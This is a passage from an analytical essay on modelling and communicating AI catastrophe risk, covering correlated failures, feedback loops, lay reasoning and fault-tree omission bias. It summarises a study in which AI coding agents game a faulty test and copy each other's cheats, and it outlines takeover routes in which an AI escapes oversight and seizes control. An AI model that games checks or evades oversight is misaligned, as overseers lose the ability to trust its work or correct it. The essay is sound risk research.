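If several sensors share a power supply, one power failure can disable them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Shachter notes that fault trees, the kind of chart Barrett and Baum used, need additions to capture it. A diagram of nodes and arrows can show it with just one node for the power supply and an arrow from that node to each sensor.

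A shared AI model could play the part of the power supply. Suppose a hospital, a bank, a court, a tax office and an electricity company each have a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0000003

Now suppose that all five rely on the same AI model, and that each year there is a 4 per cent chance that a flaw in it makes them all fail. In years without the flaw, each has about a 1 per cent chance of failing for unrelated reasons. Each institution's total risk is still 5 per cent, but the risk that all five fail together is now about 4 per cent, which is 128,000 times what it would be if their failures were independent.

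| In a given year | Independent failures | Flaw in a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| A particular institution fails | 5% | 5% |
| At least one institution fails | 22.6% | 8.9% |
| All five fail | 0.00003% | 4% |
| All five fail, if the bank has failed | 0.0006% | 80% |

The shared model makes a year without any failure more likely. A regulator who counted incidents could therefore conclude that the model had made the institutions safer, and would probably keep believing this until the flaw appeared. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, similarly argues that AI could make fewer errors than people and still cause more accidental harm if it runs connected systems that all fail together.

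The two columns of the table differ by one node in the diagram:

- **Independent failures:** hospital, bank, court, tax office, electricity company → number that fail together
- **Shared cause:** flaw in the shared model → hospital, bank, court, tax office, electricity company → number that fail together

A shared cause is easy to draw and doesn't require a loop. Getting experts to mention the shared node is harder. A specialist in hospitals and a specialist in banks might each describe their own institution correctly without knowing that both institutions use the same model. Joining their accounts without the shared node would imply that the failures were independent.

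The shared node also changes what people can learn from a failure. Shachter gives the example of patients who take the same experimental drug. If their recoveries were unrelated, doctors could learn nothing from the first patients before treating the next. Similarly, the bank's failure should alarm the hospital, because there is an 80 per cent chance that the flaw they share caused it.

Slow accumulation can make a common-cause failure worse. Suppose each of five institutions keeps staff who can take over when the model fails, and they succeed half the time, independently of the staff elsewhere. The chance that the flaw causes all five to fail is then 0.125 per cent a year. If the staff get out of practice and succeed only one time in ten, the chance rises about 19-fold, to 2.4 per cent, even though the flaw is no more likely than before. A diagram that showed only the flaw would miss this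 increase, so the diagram also needs a quantity node for how well people can still do the work.

### Do AI systems fail together?

Shared software has already caused failures in many institutions at once. In 2017 the WannaCry malware used a flaw in Windows to disrupt hospitals across Britain's National Health Service, and Bales puts the cost at £92 million. The attack illustrates the pattern in the table, but no AI model was at fault.

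Buying AI from different companies might not make failures independent, because the models could have similar weaknesses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a simulation in which five models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, acted as military or foreign-policy decision-makers. All five tended to escalate conflicts. A later study of 12 newer models had similar results. This is weak evidence of correlated failure, since models can share a tendency without failing on the same occasions. For example, two models that each get one question in ten wrong might never get the same question wrong.

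*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides stronger evidence, though of a different kind of correlation, in which one system's failure leads to another's. Vaid gave teams of AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and every correct program would fail it. The rules forbade writing code aimed at the test, so an honest agent could either submit a correct program and fail, or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated.

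In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. If three teammates responded independently at these rates, all three would cheat 83 per cent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, and less than 0.01 per cent of the time after seeing only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

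Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent.

Cheating in these experiments also had a common cause. Vaid traced much of the early cheating to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty team record and no such sentence. An expert model could show the sentence as one node with an arrow to every agent, like the power supply. To show copying, it would have to unroll the process into rounds, with arrows from each agent's work in one round to other agents' work in the next.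 Changing the sentence deals with the common cause, while warnings slow the copying.

Outside an experiment, it can be hard to tell whether agents copied a behavior or all had it because of a common cause. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up ways of cheating from a message board. The foundation cautions that the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem in several experiments by changing only what agents saw in the record.

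The experimental conditions were very different from those in hospitals and banks. Every task was a programming problem, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Mixing models might therefore limit the spread of cheating, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. These results justify drawing arrows between AI systems that can see one another's work, but they don't measure how often institutions that rely on AI would fail together, so the 4 per cent in the example remains an assumption.

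### Several crises at once

Different harms can also combine into a catastrophe without sharing a cause or being copies of one another. Bales calls this a "polycrisis" and divides the argument into three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, wider access to biological weapons, and unemployment. The second is that these harms will interact and together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The third is that the total damage will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales thinks the argument complements Kasirzadeh's account of accumulated damage and a trigger.

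Bales assumes that no single actor will dominate the world, that change will be slow enough for people to respond, and that no AI agent will pursue a goal without limit. These assumptions rule out the standard stories of sudden takeover, leaving the question of whether AI could lead to catastrophe without one.

The claim about interaction is the hardest to show in a diagram. Suppose that, on their own, a cyberattack on hospitals would do 10 units of harm and disinformation would do 5. If they don't interact, the total is 15. But if the disinformation convinces patients to ignore official advice about which hospitals are still open, the total might be 40. The diagram could have the same two arrows in both cases, from "cyberattack" and "disinformation" to "harm", with only the numbers behind the "harm" node changed. Adding a node for "patients follow official advice", with an arrow from disinformation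 and another to harm, would show readers how one crisis makes the other worse.

Bales aims to show only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve more study, and compares this to NASA looking for ways a space mission could fail without arguing that it will. He therefore sets aside possible benefits, such as AI helping cyber defenders more than attackers. That is reasonable when looking for threats, but an expert model should also include interactions that reduce harm. For example, the same surveillance that threatens people's freedom might expose a group building a biological weapon.

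## Can lay people follow diagrams and accounts that contain feedback?

In a mental-models study, interviewees may not think in terms of feedback loops, and readers of the finished message may not be able to work out what a loop does.

### How people picture a causal cycle

People sometimes describe causes that run in a circle. *A Generative Model of Causal Cycles* (Rehder and Martin, 2011) describes a task in which people draw arrows between listed features to show which cause which. When the features belonged to mental disorders such as depression, 65 per cent of the drawings contained a cycle.

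People can draw a cycle without reasoning about it. Rehder and Martin tested a theory that people simplify a cycle by unrolling it for a single step, considering how two things affect each other once and thinking no further ahead. The theory is plausible because things rarely cause each other constantly and simultaneously, and nobody can picture an endless chain of steps.

In two experiments, 96 students at New York University learned about an invented category of star, car or shrimp with four typical features. Two features caused each other, and a third caused the fourth. The students then rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that examples belonged to the category. Under the theory, each missing feature counted separately against an example, so an example lacking two features should have scored lower than one lacking only one.

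The students did the opposite. When causes produced their effects 75 per cent of the time, examples that lacked both features of a linked pair scored 69 on average, and examples that lacked only one feature scored 34. When causes always worked, the scores were 67 and 21. The students seem to have checked whether linked features went together. Rehder and Martin built this check into their own model, which still unrolled the cycle for one step.

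Rehder's later *Reasoning With Causal Cycles* (2017) raises more doubts about unrolling. Its four experiments gave evidence against dynamic Bayesian networks as a description of how people reason, and for "chain graphs". A chain graph joins two variables that affect each other with a line without an arrowhead, to represent the state they settle into. One of the two successful versions also unfolds over time, so the experiments don't show that people ignore time altogether.

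If people tend to think about where a cycle settles, they could misread the example of the two competing firms. They might correctly expect the firms to end up with similar levels of oversight but miss that both levels keep falling. The evidence is indirect because it comes from people judging whether something belongs to a category, which is different from predicting what will happen next.

### Describing every link but missing the loop

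*How does the Human Mind Think and Learn about Feedback Loops?* (Kastens and Shipley, 2023) reviews reasons why feedback loops are hard to understand. One is that most people can hold only three to five items in mind while they work on a problem, and even the smallest loop, with two nodes and two links, has four.

People also tend to see a series of events as a line. In experiments by the psychologist Barbara Tversky's group, students read about four events and drew a simple diagram of them. Some sets of events formed a repeating cycle, such as waking up, going to work, coming home and going to sleep. Only 20 per cent of the students drew the cycle returning to its start. The researchers then tried several ways of making the repetition more obvious, but even with the most effective one, more than 40 per cent drew a line.

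Experienced managers can also miss feedback loops in their own business. For *Shed light on dark feedback loops!*, Schaffernicht (2017) interviewed nine owners and executives of vineyards in Chile's Maule region for an hour each about the next five years, then turned each interview into a map of causes and searched it for loops. The nine maps contained 50 loops, but the interviewees had recognised only five, and six of the nine interviewees had recognised none.

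One executive explained that a higher wine price brings in more money, which lets the vineyard grow fewer grapes per hectare. This improves quality and supports a still higher price, and the executive recognised this as a loop. The executive also said that a high price encourages more planting and that more production lowers the price, but did not connect these statements into a loop that would limit the price rise.

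Nine people are too few to show how common this is. The interviewees also never saw their maps, and Schaffernicht could count a loop as recognised only if an interviewee mentioned it. Some might have spotted more loops if asked.

The winemakers may help explain the 65 per cent in the drawing task. A person who draws arrows between symptoms one at a time can complete a cycle without noticing it. A coder who ticks off arrows could likewise record a loop that the interviewee never noticed, so statements such as "and that starts it all over again" need their own code.

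### What a loop costs in a written account

Kaba, Küçükkolbaşı and Destan (2026), in *Decisions under Narrative Complexity*, measured how much harder a text is to understand when it contains a loop. They recruited a sample of 1,800 people that matched the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read three short texts, one about a factory, one about immigration and one that used made-up terms such as "aetheric energy flux".

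The simplest texts described a chain of three variables. In the factory version, cheaper energy leads to more automated production, which leads to fewer defects. Other texts had four or five variables, and the longest included a branch. Another version had three variables, and the last two affected each other through negative feedback, which weakens a change without cancelling it.

Participants studied each text for two minutes and could take a note of up to 70 characters. They then decided whether to spend $5 of a $10 bonus on raising the second variable in order to lower the third, for example by automating more to reduce defects. Spending the money was always the right choice. They also answered questions about which variables affected which. The main comprehension question asked about the effect of the second variable on the third:

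| Text | Errors on the main comprehension question | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Three-variable chain | 11% | 21% |
| Four-variable chain | 1.6 to 2.1 points more | 0.9 to 1.3 points more |
| Five-variable chain | 2.2 to 2.9 points more | 3.5 points more |
| Three variables with a loop | 5.3 to 5.7 points more | About 4.5 points more |

The increases for the four-variable chain are small enough to be chance. The ranges come from two ways of adjusting for differences between participants.

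Kaba and colleagues' summary and table give different figures for comprehension errors. In the summary, errors rose by 23 per cent with the five-variable chain and by 41 per cent with the loop, from a starting rate of about 18 per cent. The figures in the table work out to increases of about 20 to 26 per cent for the chain and 48 to 52 per cent for the loop, from a starting rate of 11 per cent. Kaba and colleagues don't explain the difference, but in both sets of figures, the loop caused roughly twice as many extra errors as the chain.

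For decisions, the effects of the loop and the five-variable chain are too close to rank. They differ by one percentage point, and each estimate has a standard error of more than one point.

Even with the loop, participants answered about three-quarters or more of the comprehension questions correctly, so these results are less discouraging than the 41 per cent figure alone suggests. But the text was short and contained only one small loop, and the participants had money at stake.

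The long chain and the loop also seem to cause different mistakes. With the five-variable chain, the error rate on a simple question about the first link was about three points higher, so some people had probably forgotten that link. The loop didn't clearly increase errors on that question. Kaba and colleagues conclude that readers of the loop could remember the links but had trouble working out their combined effect. They suggest that a memory aid might help with a long chain, while a loop may need a picture.

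### An experiment in which loops seemed to help

*Quantifying the Utility of Complexity and Feedback Loops in Causal Models* (Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg, 2023) did use pictures, and its results seem to contradict Kaba's. Participants were given eight everyday problems, each with a causal diagram and four possible answers. In one problem, Jay works more than 60 hours a week at his start-up and neglects his family. The best answer was to hire more employees and delegate technical tasks, and the diagram had an arrow from "delegation" to "effective time management".

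The first experiment, with 598 people, varied only the size of the diagram. Accuracy fell from 76 per cent with two nodes to 70 per cent with eleven. In the second experiment, with 797 people, half of the diagrams contained a two-node loop. In Jay's case, staying focused improved time management, which made it easier to stay focused. People chose the best answer 74 per cent of the time with a loop and 69 per cent without one.

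| Number of nodes | First experiment | Second experiment, with a loop | Second experiment, without a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 76% | 74% | 66% |
| 7 | 73% | 73% | 70% |
| 9 | 71% | 72% | 68% |

Korshakova and colleagues suggest that a loop may prompt people to consider the system as a whole. But participants could choose correctly for Jay without following the loop, because delegation had its own arrow to the goal and they could ignore the part about staying focused. In Kaba's experiment, by contrast, the question was about the two variables in the loop.

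The loops also differed. All of Korshakova's arrows were positive, so the feedback reinforced the original effect, and someone who overlooked it would still get the direction of that effect right. Kaba's readers had to judge whether the feedback was strong enough to cancel the benefit of acting.

| | Kaba and colleagues | Korshakova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Short text, studied for two minutes | Diagram shown with the question |
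| Loop | Negative: weakens the change | Positive: strengthens the change |
| Did the answer depend on the looped variables? | Yes | No |
| Measure | Understanding of links, and a choice to pay or not | Choosing the best of four options |
| Comparison | A three-variable chain | A diagram with as many nodes and arrows |
| Result | More errors with a loop | Better choices with a loop |

The last comparison may have favoured the diagram with the loop. With three nodes and three arrows, a diagram without a loop has to connect every pair of nodes, whereas a loop uses two arrows on one pair and leaves another pair unconnected. The arrow from delegation may simply have been easier to find in the diagram with the loop.

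The first experiment supports this explanation. Its participants averaged 74 per cent accuracy with diagrams of three, five, seven and nine nodes, about the same as participants in the second experiment achieved with looped diagrams. The second experiment's diagrams without loops may therefore have been unusually hard to use, though the comparison is only suggestive because different people took part in the two experiments.

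*Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making* (accepted manuscript) suggests that larger diagrams may make it harder to match a node to an answer that is worded differently. If so, the test partly measured how well participants could find the useful part of a diagram. The paper also acknowledges that the study did not measure what participants already knew about the topics.

To test whether diagrams make feedback loops easier to follow, researchers would need to give people the same loop and the same question and change only the format. Mason's *Use of External Representations in Reasoning about Causality* (2013) compared diagrams with text for formal causal models and found an advantage for diagrams with abstract labels. Neither Kaba nor Korshakova made that comparison for feedback loops.

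### Climate change and slow accumulation

Climate change is a useful comparison for gradual AI risks because its causes build up over decades and researchers have repeatedly studied lay people's beliefs about it. Kempton interviewed Americans in about 1990 for *American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming*. Most had heard of the greenhouse effect, but they fitted it into what they already knew about the ozone layer, photosynthesis, ordinary air pollution and the weather. Someone who hears about gradual disempowerment for the first time might similarly think it is another name for unemployment.

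Ann Bostrom and colleagues (1994) found the same confusion with ozone in the mental-models interviews they reported in *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* The interviewees generally thought that global warming was bad and very likely, but they didn't understand how it worked. In a companion paper, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) used the interview findings to write a questionnaire for well-educated people, who also had little idea that carbon dioxide would be the main cause.

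Later studies showed uneven progress. *Now what do people know about global climate change?* (Bostrom, Reynolds and Hudson, 2011) describes 56 interviews from 2008 in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. By then, 51 per cent of interviewees named fossil fuels as a cause and nearly a third named carbon dioxide. But 60 per cent named "pollution", which for some of them included litter. Interviewees almost never mentioned feedback loops or ecological thresholds.

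Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues (2010) gave the questionnaire from 1992 to a similarly educated group in 2009. In *Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, they report that respondents now rarely blamed the ozone layer and were much more likely to mention energy use. But in the 2008 interviews, ozone depletion came up almost as often as carbon dioxide. The survey respondents were well educated, which may explain some of the difference.

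The climate interviews show that people can learn more about a hazard's causes over the years and still not mention its feedback. They don't show whether people would understand the feedback if someone explained it, because a good mental-models interviewer avoids explaining.

*Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World* (Sterman, 2011) gives evidence of a harder problem, because the people in its main example had the relevant explanation in front of them. Sterman and a colleague gave graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a description of how emissions affect the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. The students estimated how much carbon dioxide the oceans and plants would remove, then sketched the emissions that would stabilize the amount in the air by 2100.

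The task needs no calculus. If people emit 10 units a year and nature removes 5, the air gains 5 units every year, so holding emissions at 10 doesn't stop the rise. But 84 per cent of the students drew something inconsistent with this arithmetic, and 63 per cent thought that stable emissions would stop the rise even if they remained above removal. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

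This mistake is about accumulation and can occur without any feedback. Suppose a tax office has 80 officials who can work without its AI, and each year six leave and the office trains two more. Departures are steady, but after ten years only 40 of these officials are left. A reader who thinks like Sterman's students might hear that departures have stopped rising and conclude that the office is safe.

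Sterman also warns that people underestimate delays. People can wait for a kettle to whistle because they can take it off the heat at once. With a slower hazard, waiting for signs of harm is sensible only if people can notice the harm, agree on a response and make it work in time. If the tax office needed years to train replacements, it would have to start training them before the shortage became obvious.

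### What helps

Comparing examples may be one of the better ways to teach a pattern. Kastens and Shipley describe a classic experiment in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

Participants did by far the best when they had first read two stories with a similar solution and written down what the stories had in common. Reading only one story rarely helped. In one of the two stories, a general sent small groups of soldiers along several roads to a fortress, and in the other, firefighters surrounded a burning oil well with small hoses.

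That experiment was about rays converging on a target, so it doesn't show that comparison helps people understand feedback. Kastens and Shipley had begun testing the approach with feedback loops in four college courses. Sterman's evidence is a reason not to rely on a single analogy. He uses a bathtub to explain accumulation, but people make the same mistakes in problems about actual bathtubs.

The choice of examples also matters. In Kastens and Shipley's early data, students who first met feedback in anatomy or physiology seemed to find reinforcing loops harder to recognise than other students did, perhaps because most loops in those courses restore balance. If a leaflet's only example of feedback is a thermostat, readers could come to expect competition between AI firms to correct itself.

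Drawing can help people keep track of the links. Kastens and Shipley point out that someone who has put one link on paper can stop holding it in mind and think about the next. Other people can also point to a gap in the drawing or add an influence. Schaffernicht recommends software that draws people's causal maps as they talk and highlights any loops. A mental-models interviewer would have to save this for the end of the interview to avoid suggesting loops to people.

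The evidence for written notes is weaker. In one analysis by Kaba and colleagues, the share of wrong decisions was eight percentage points lower among people who took notes. When they compared each person's results with and without notes, they found no clear difference. The first result may arise because careful people both take notes and make better decisions.

Interactive simulations, which Sterman recommends, would give readers guided practice. A reader could change how many officials the tax office trains and watch the total rise or fall, which would challenge the belief that steady departures mean a steady workforce.

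### Would the findings carry over to AI?

None of these studies was about AI catastrophe. Kaba's comparison of topics gives the best clue to how far their findings apply to it. The loop raised the rate of wrong decisions from 26 to 34 per cent in the made-up setting and from 18 to 23 per cent in the factory, but only from 18 to 19 per cent for immigration. Kaba and colleagues think that participants relied on their political beliefs instead of causal reasoning when the topic was immigration.

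AI could resemble either the made-up setting or immigration, depending on the reader. A reader with no view of how AI might affect government would have to rely on the diagram and could find a loop hard to follow. A reader with strong opinions about AI companies might answer from those opinions, whatever the diagram looked like. Simplifying the diagram would help the first reader more than the second.

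The experimenters could also mark answers right or wrong because they had set the rules. Experts disagree about whether public resistance would slow gradual disempowerment, so a test could measure only whether people had understood a particular account of it.

None of these experiments compared a loop with an unrolled version of the same loop. Korshakova's largest diagram had 11 nodes, and people used it less well than the smallest. The unrolled chain for the two firms has 22 nodes, but readers might find it easier than a chain of that size would usually be if they notice that every arrow represents the same rule.

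## Could the diagram tilt lay comparisons toward sudden takeover?

Researchers who compare interviews with an expert diagram use it to decide which lay beliefs count as knowledge of the hazard. If most of its nodes describe an AI system seizing control, people who worry about other risks could appear ignorant. This could happen if the diagram has no branch for a gradual route, if it covers takeover in more detail, if the takeover nodes form a more vivid story, or if coders treat remarks about jobs and dependence as off topic.

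Interviewees in a mental-models study don't normally see the diagram. Experts check it, coders use it, and the public sees its contents later, in the survey and the message. An omission from the diagram could therefore mislead the researchers well before it misleads the public.

No published study appears to have applied all five steps of the mental-models approach to AI catastrophe, so the evidence is indirect. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a related study in which Jensen and colleagues interviewed 25 members of the US public and 20 AI experts about AI in general. Both groups wanted human oversight where the stakes are high. In *RiskLens* (2026), participants drew diagrams of how they would assess the risks of an AI product, before and after using a tool for exploring past incidents. The workshop *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026)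 still lists as an open question whether researchers can meaningfully compare people's mental models of AI systems across studies.

### A route without a branch

The best evidence on omission comes from cars that won't start. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published two years earlier, in which students looked at a fault tree of possible causes. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. All of them estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch would account for:

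| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "other" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

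Ignitions still fail when their branch is removed, so the students should have moved those failures to "other". In the middle column, the missing branches accounted for 39 points, but the students moved only about 6 of them to "other" and gave the rest to the causes they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that cars failed to start less often overall.

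Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Those who saw the first shortened tree gave "other" 21.5 points when it should have had 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh because the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing points to "other", compared with 16 per cent for the students. However, there were only 29 mechanics in the whole comparison. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

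This is a warning to anyone who plans to check an expert model by asking more experts whether anything is missing. Slovic and colleagues also list kinds of danger that technical experts tend to overlook, including slow, cumulative effects and failures with a shared cause. People had long counted mining accidents among the harms of burning coal, but were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables were not kept apart.

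Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether the effect arises because people fail to think of the missing causes, because they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or because of how credible the tree's cover story is. They found that failing to think of the causes was a broad problem and that unclear categories could add to it. The right category would often be unclear for AI risks. For example, a reader could file the collapse of a hospital that depends on AI under "cyberattack" if hackers set it off, even if the hospital failed because its staff could no longer work without the system.

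Reminding people to think about other causes might not be enough. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who came up with more reasons for a fault gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who came up with fewer. Thinking of many reasons felt difficult, and they seem to have taken that difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. Asking survey respondents to name ten more ways AI could cause a catastrophe might have the same effect.

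Suppose that people shown a full diagram of AI routes would give 30 points each to takeover and misuse, 20 to gradual disempowerment, 10 to accumulative collapse and 10 to "other". If the diagram left out the two slow routes, their 30 points should move to "other", raising it to 40. If people moved only 16 per cent of the missing points, as the students did, "other" would rise to only about 15, and takeover would rise from 30 to about 43 even though nobody had learned anything new about it.

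The starting numbers are invented. The car experiment may not transfer well, because most people have dealt with a flat battery but nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. The students also had to divide 100 points, so any points they didn't give to "other" had to go to the listed causes. A survey in which people rated each route separately wouldn't force takeover's rating up, but it would still have no question about the missing route.

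### Ten nodes for takeover and one for disempowerment

A route with ten nodes may look more important than a route with one, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on omission. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that adding detail to a branch had only small effects on how likely people thought it was, but splitting one branch into two increased the weight people gave it.

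So the arrangement of the ten nodes matters. A single chain in which an AI escapes, copies itself, earns money and seizes control is one detailed branch, but separate branches for takeover by cyberattack, engineered disease and persuasion split the route into three.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that splitting matters because people judging the chances of several listed events seem to start by giving each an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. With one branch each for takeover, misuse and gradual disempowerment, each route would start at a third. Splitting takeover into three would make five branches and raise its starting share to 60 per cent. If gradual disempowerment were split into the economy, culture and the state instead, its starting share would rise to 60 per cent.

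The wording of a question can have a similar effect without changing a list. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" brings seven days to mind. In a 2003 study, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged the candidate's chance of getting the job. Their median answer was 40 per cent with the first kind of wording and 23 per cent with the second. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans in *Revisiting Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. They found a weaker effect in most of the judgments, but did not find it consistently when people chose between bets.

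This makes the effect a real but limited concern. It should be strongest where people know least, which probably includes most of what an AI diagram would cover. Even the experts' list of 24 risks has overlapping entries. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI helping to make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Their experts rated each risk's severity separately, so the overlap didn't lower the ratings of other risks. A lay survey that asked people to divide 100 points across the same list would in effect include misuse twice.

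Unequal detail can also distort a study's scores. Suppose researchers write one knowledge question per node, and the survey ends up with ten questions about takeover and one about disempowerment. Someone who understands only takeover would score 91 per cent, while someone who understands only disempowerment would score 9 per cent, however likely they think either route is.

### Nodes in which an AI is the one acting

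Nodes on a takeover route tend to describe the actions of an AI, which deceives its developers, escapes and seizes control. Nodes on a gradual route more often describe the actions of a firm that automates its hiring or a government that stops training officials. Critics argue that describing software in such human terms misleads people about what it can do.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 Americans. Participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other gave the same information but referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether people could lose control of AI,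 whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society.

The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, they favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control, and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the result on fear of losing control was inconclusive. A single session can't show how years of such language might affect people.

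The experiment changed the language but not the content. Takeover and gradual disempowerment differ in what happens, so rewriting "the AI seizes the power grid" as "control of the grid passes to the AI" might not make the two routes equally vivid. Another group in the same experiment, 97 people who read unedited articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI, gives some idea of the effect of content. Afterwards they had less confidence in safety testing and saw AI's effect on society as much less positive. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not.

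The articles didn't clearly change participants' answers about losing control of AI, the belief a takeover story might seem most likely to affect. Their views on whether AI would replace workers also stayed about the same. This is some evidence against the worry that stories of catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms, but it isn't strong. The questions asked whether AI would match or replace people at work and whether participants would prefer it, not how much they worried about lost jobs. This part of the analysis also had no comparison group.

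Older research on causes of death gives more reason to worry about vividness. Slovic and colleagues report that students and members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. Diabetes killed about twice as many people as homicide, but participants' estimates for homicide were almost four times those for diabetes. In issues sampled over a year, two newspapers ran 528 articles about homicides and one about diabetes. Participants tended to underestimate causes that were undramatic, killed one person at a time and were common in non-fatal form. A tax office's gradual loss of trained staff is more like diabetes than homicide in this respect.

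People's estimates closely followed newspaper coverage, even after allowing for how common each cause was. Slovic and colleagues caution that editors may instead have been printing what readers already cared about. Vivid stories can also make a risk seem less real. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that films such as *The Terminator* have made AI takeover easy to picture but have also made it seem like something that happens only in films.

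### Coding a remark about dependence

Suppose an interviewer asks a woman who works for a local council to talk about the dangers of AI, and she answers:

"I can't see robots taking over. But the computer does the benefit claims now, and the two women who used to check them have gone. If it got one wrong, nobody would notice. They couldn't go back, because there's no one left who knows how. Every council's doing it, because it's cheaper. You end up with a few big companies running everything, and people like me don't get a say."

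A takeover-only diagram might have five nodes: AI with unintended aims → AI escapes oversight → AI gains resources → AI seizes control → people permanently lose control. A wider one would add nodes for the cost of staff, work handed to AI, human skills, the ability to reverse a handover, concentrated power and people's influence. The same invented answer would produce two very different records:

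| Statement | Takeover-only diagram | Wider diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Robots won't take over | "AI seizes control", which she doubts | The same |
| The computer does the claims, and the checkers have gone | Off the topic | Work handed to AI → weaker oversight |
| Nobody would notice a mistake | "AI escapes oversight", a poor match | Weaker oversight |
| They couldn't go back | Off the topic | Lost skills → handover hard to reverse |
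| Every council does it because it's cheaper | Off the topic | Cost of staff → work handed to AI |
| A few companies run everything, and she has no say | Off the topic | Concentrated power → less influence for people |

Researchers using the takeover-only diagram would conclude that she knows almost nothing about how AI could cause a catastrophe and doubts the main danger, so their leaflet would explain how an AI might escape. With the wider diagram, they would see that she has described much of a gradual route from her own experience. Their leaflet could then concentrate on two points she hasn't mentioned, that a government might come to need its citizens less and that the losses might become permanent.

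The poor match in the third row could do more harm than the remarks left out. Oversight fails in the takeover diagram because an AI evades it, but in her account it fails because the council got rid of the people who did the checking. A coder who ticked the node anyway would record a belief she doesn't hold, and the error would be hard to find later because it would look like an ordinary match.

The coders' list of statements that don't fit the diagram helps guard against this tilt. If 15 of 20 interviewees talked about jobs and dependence, the gap in the diagram would be hard to miss. But this works only if the researchers regard those remarks as answers to their question. A team that had defined AI catastrophe as takeover from the start could read the same list and conclude that the public needs to be taught what AI catastrophe means.

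### What people already believe about AI risk

How much this matters depends on what people believe before they see a message. Brauner and colleagues surveyed 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short scenarios, which ranged from AI that "creates many jobs" to AI that "considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on how likely they were within ten years, how risky and useful they would be, and whether they would be good or bad.

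On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. But *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the public thought existential threats were likely and was deeply concerned about them, while the experts considered them very unlikely. Both groups saw serious danger in criminal misuse.

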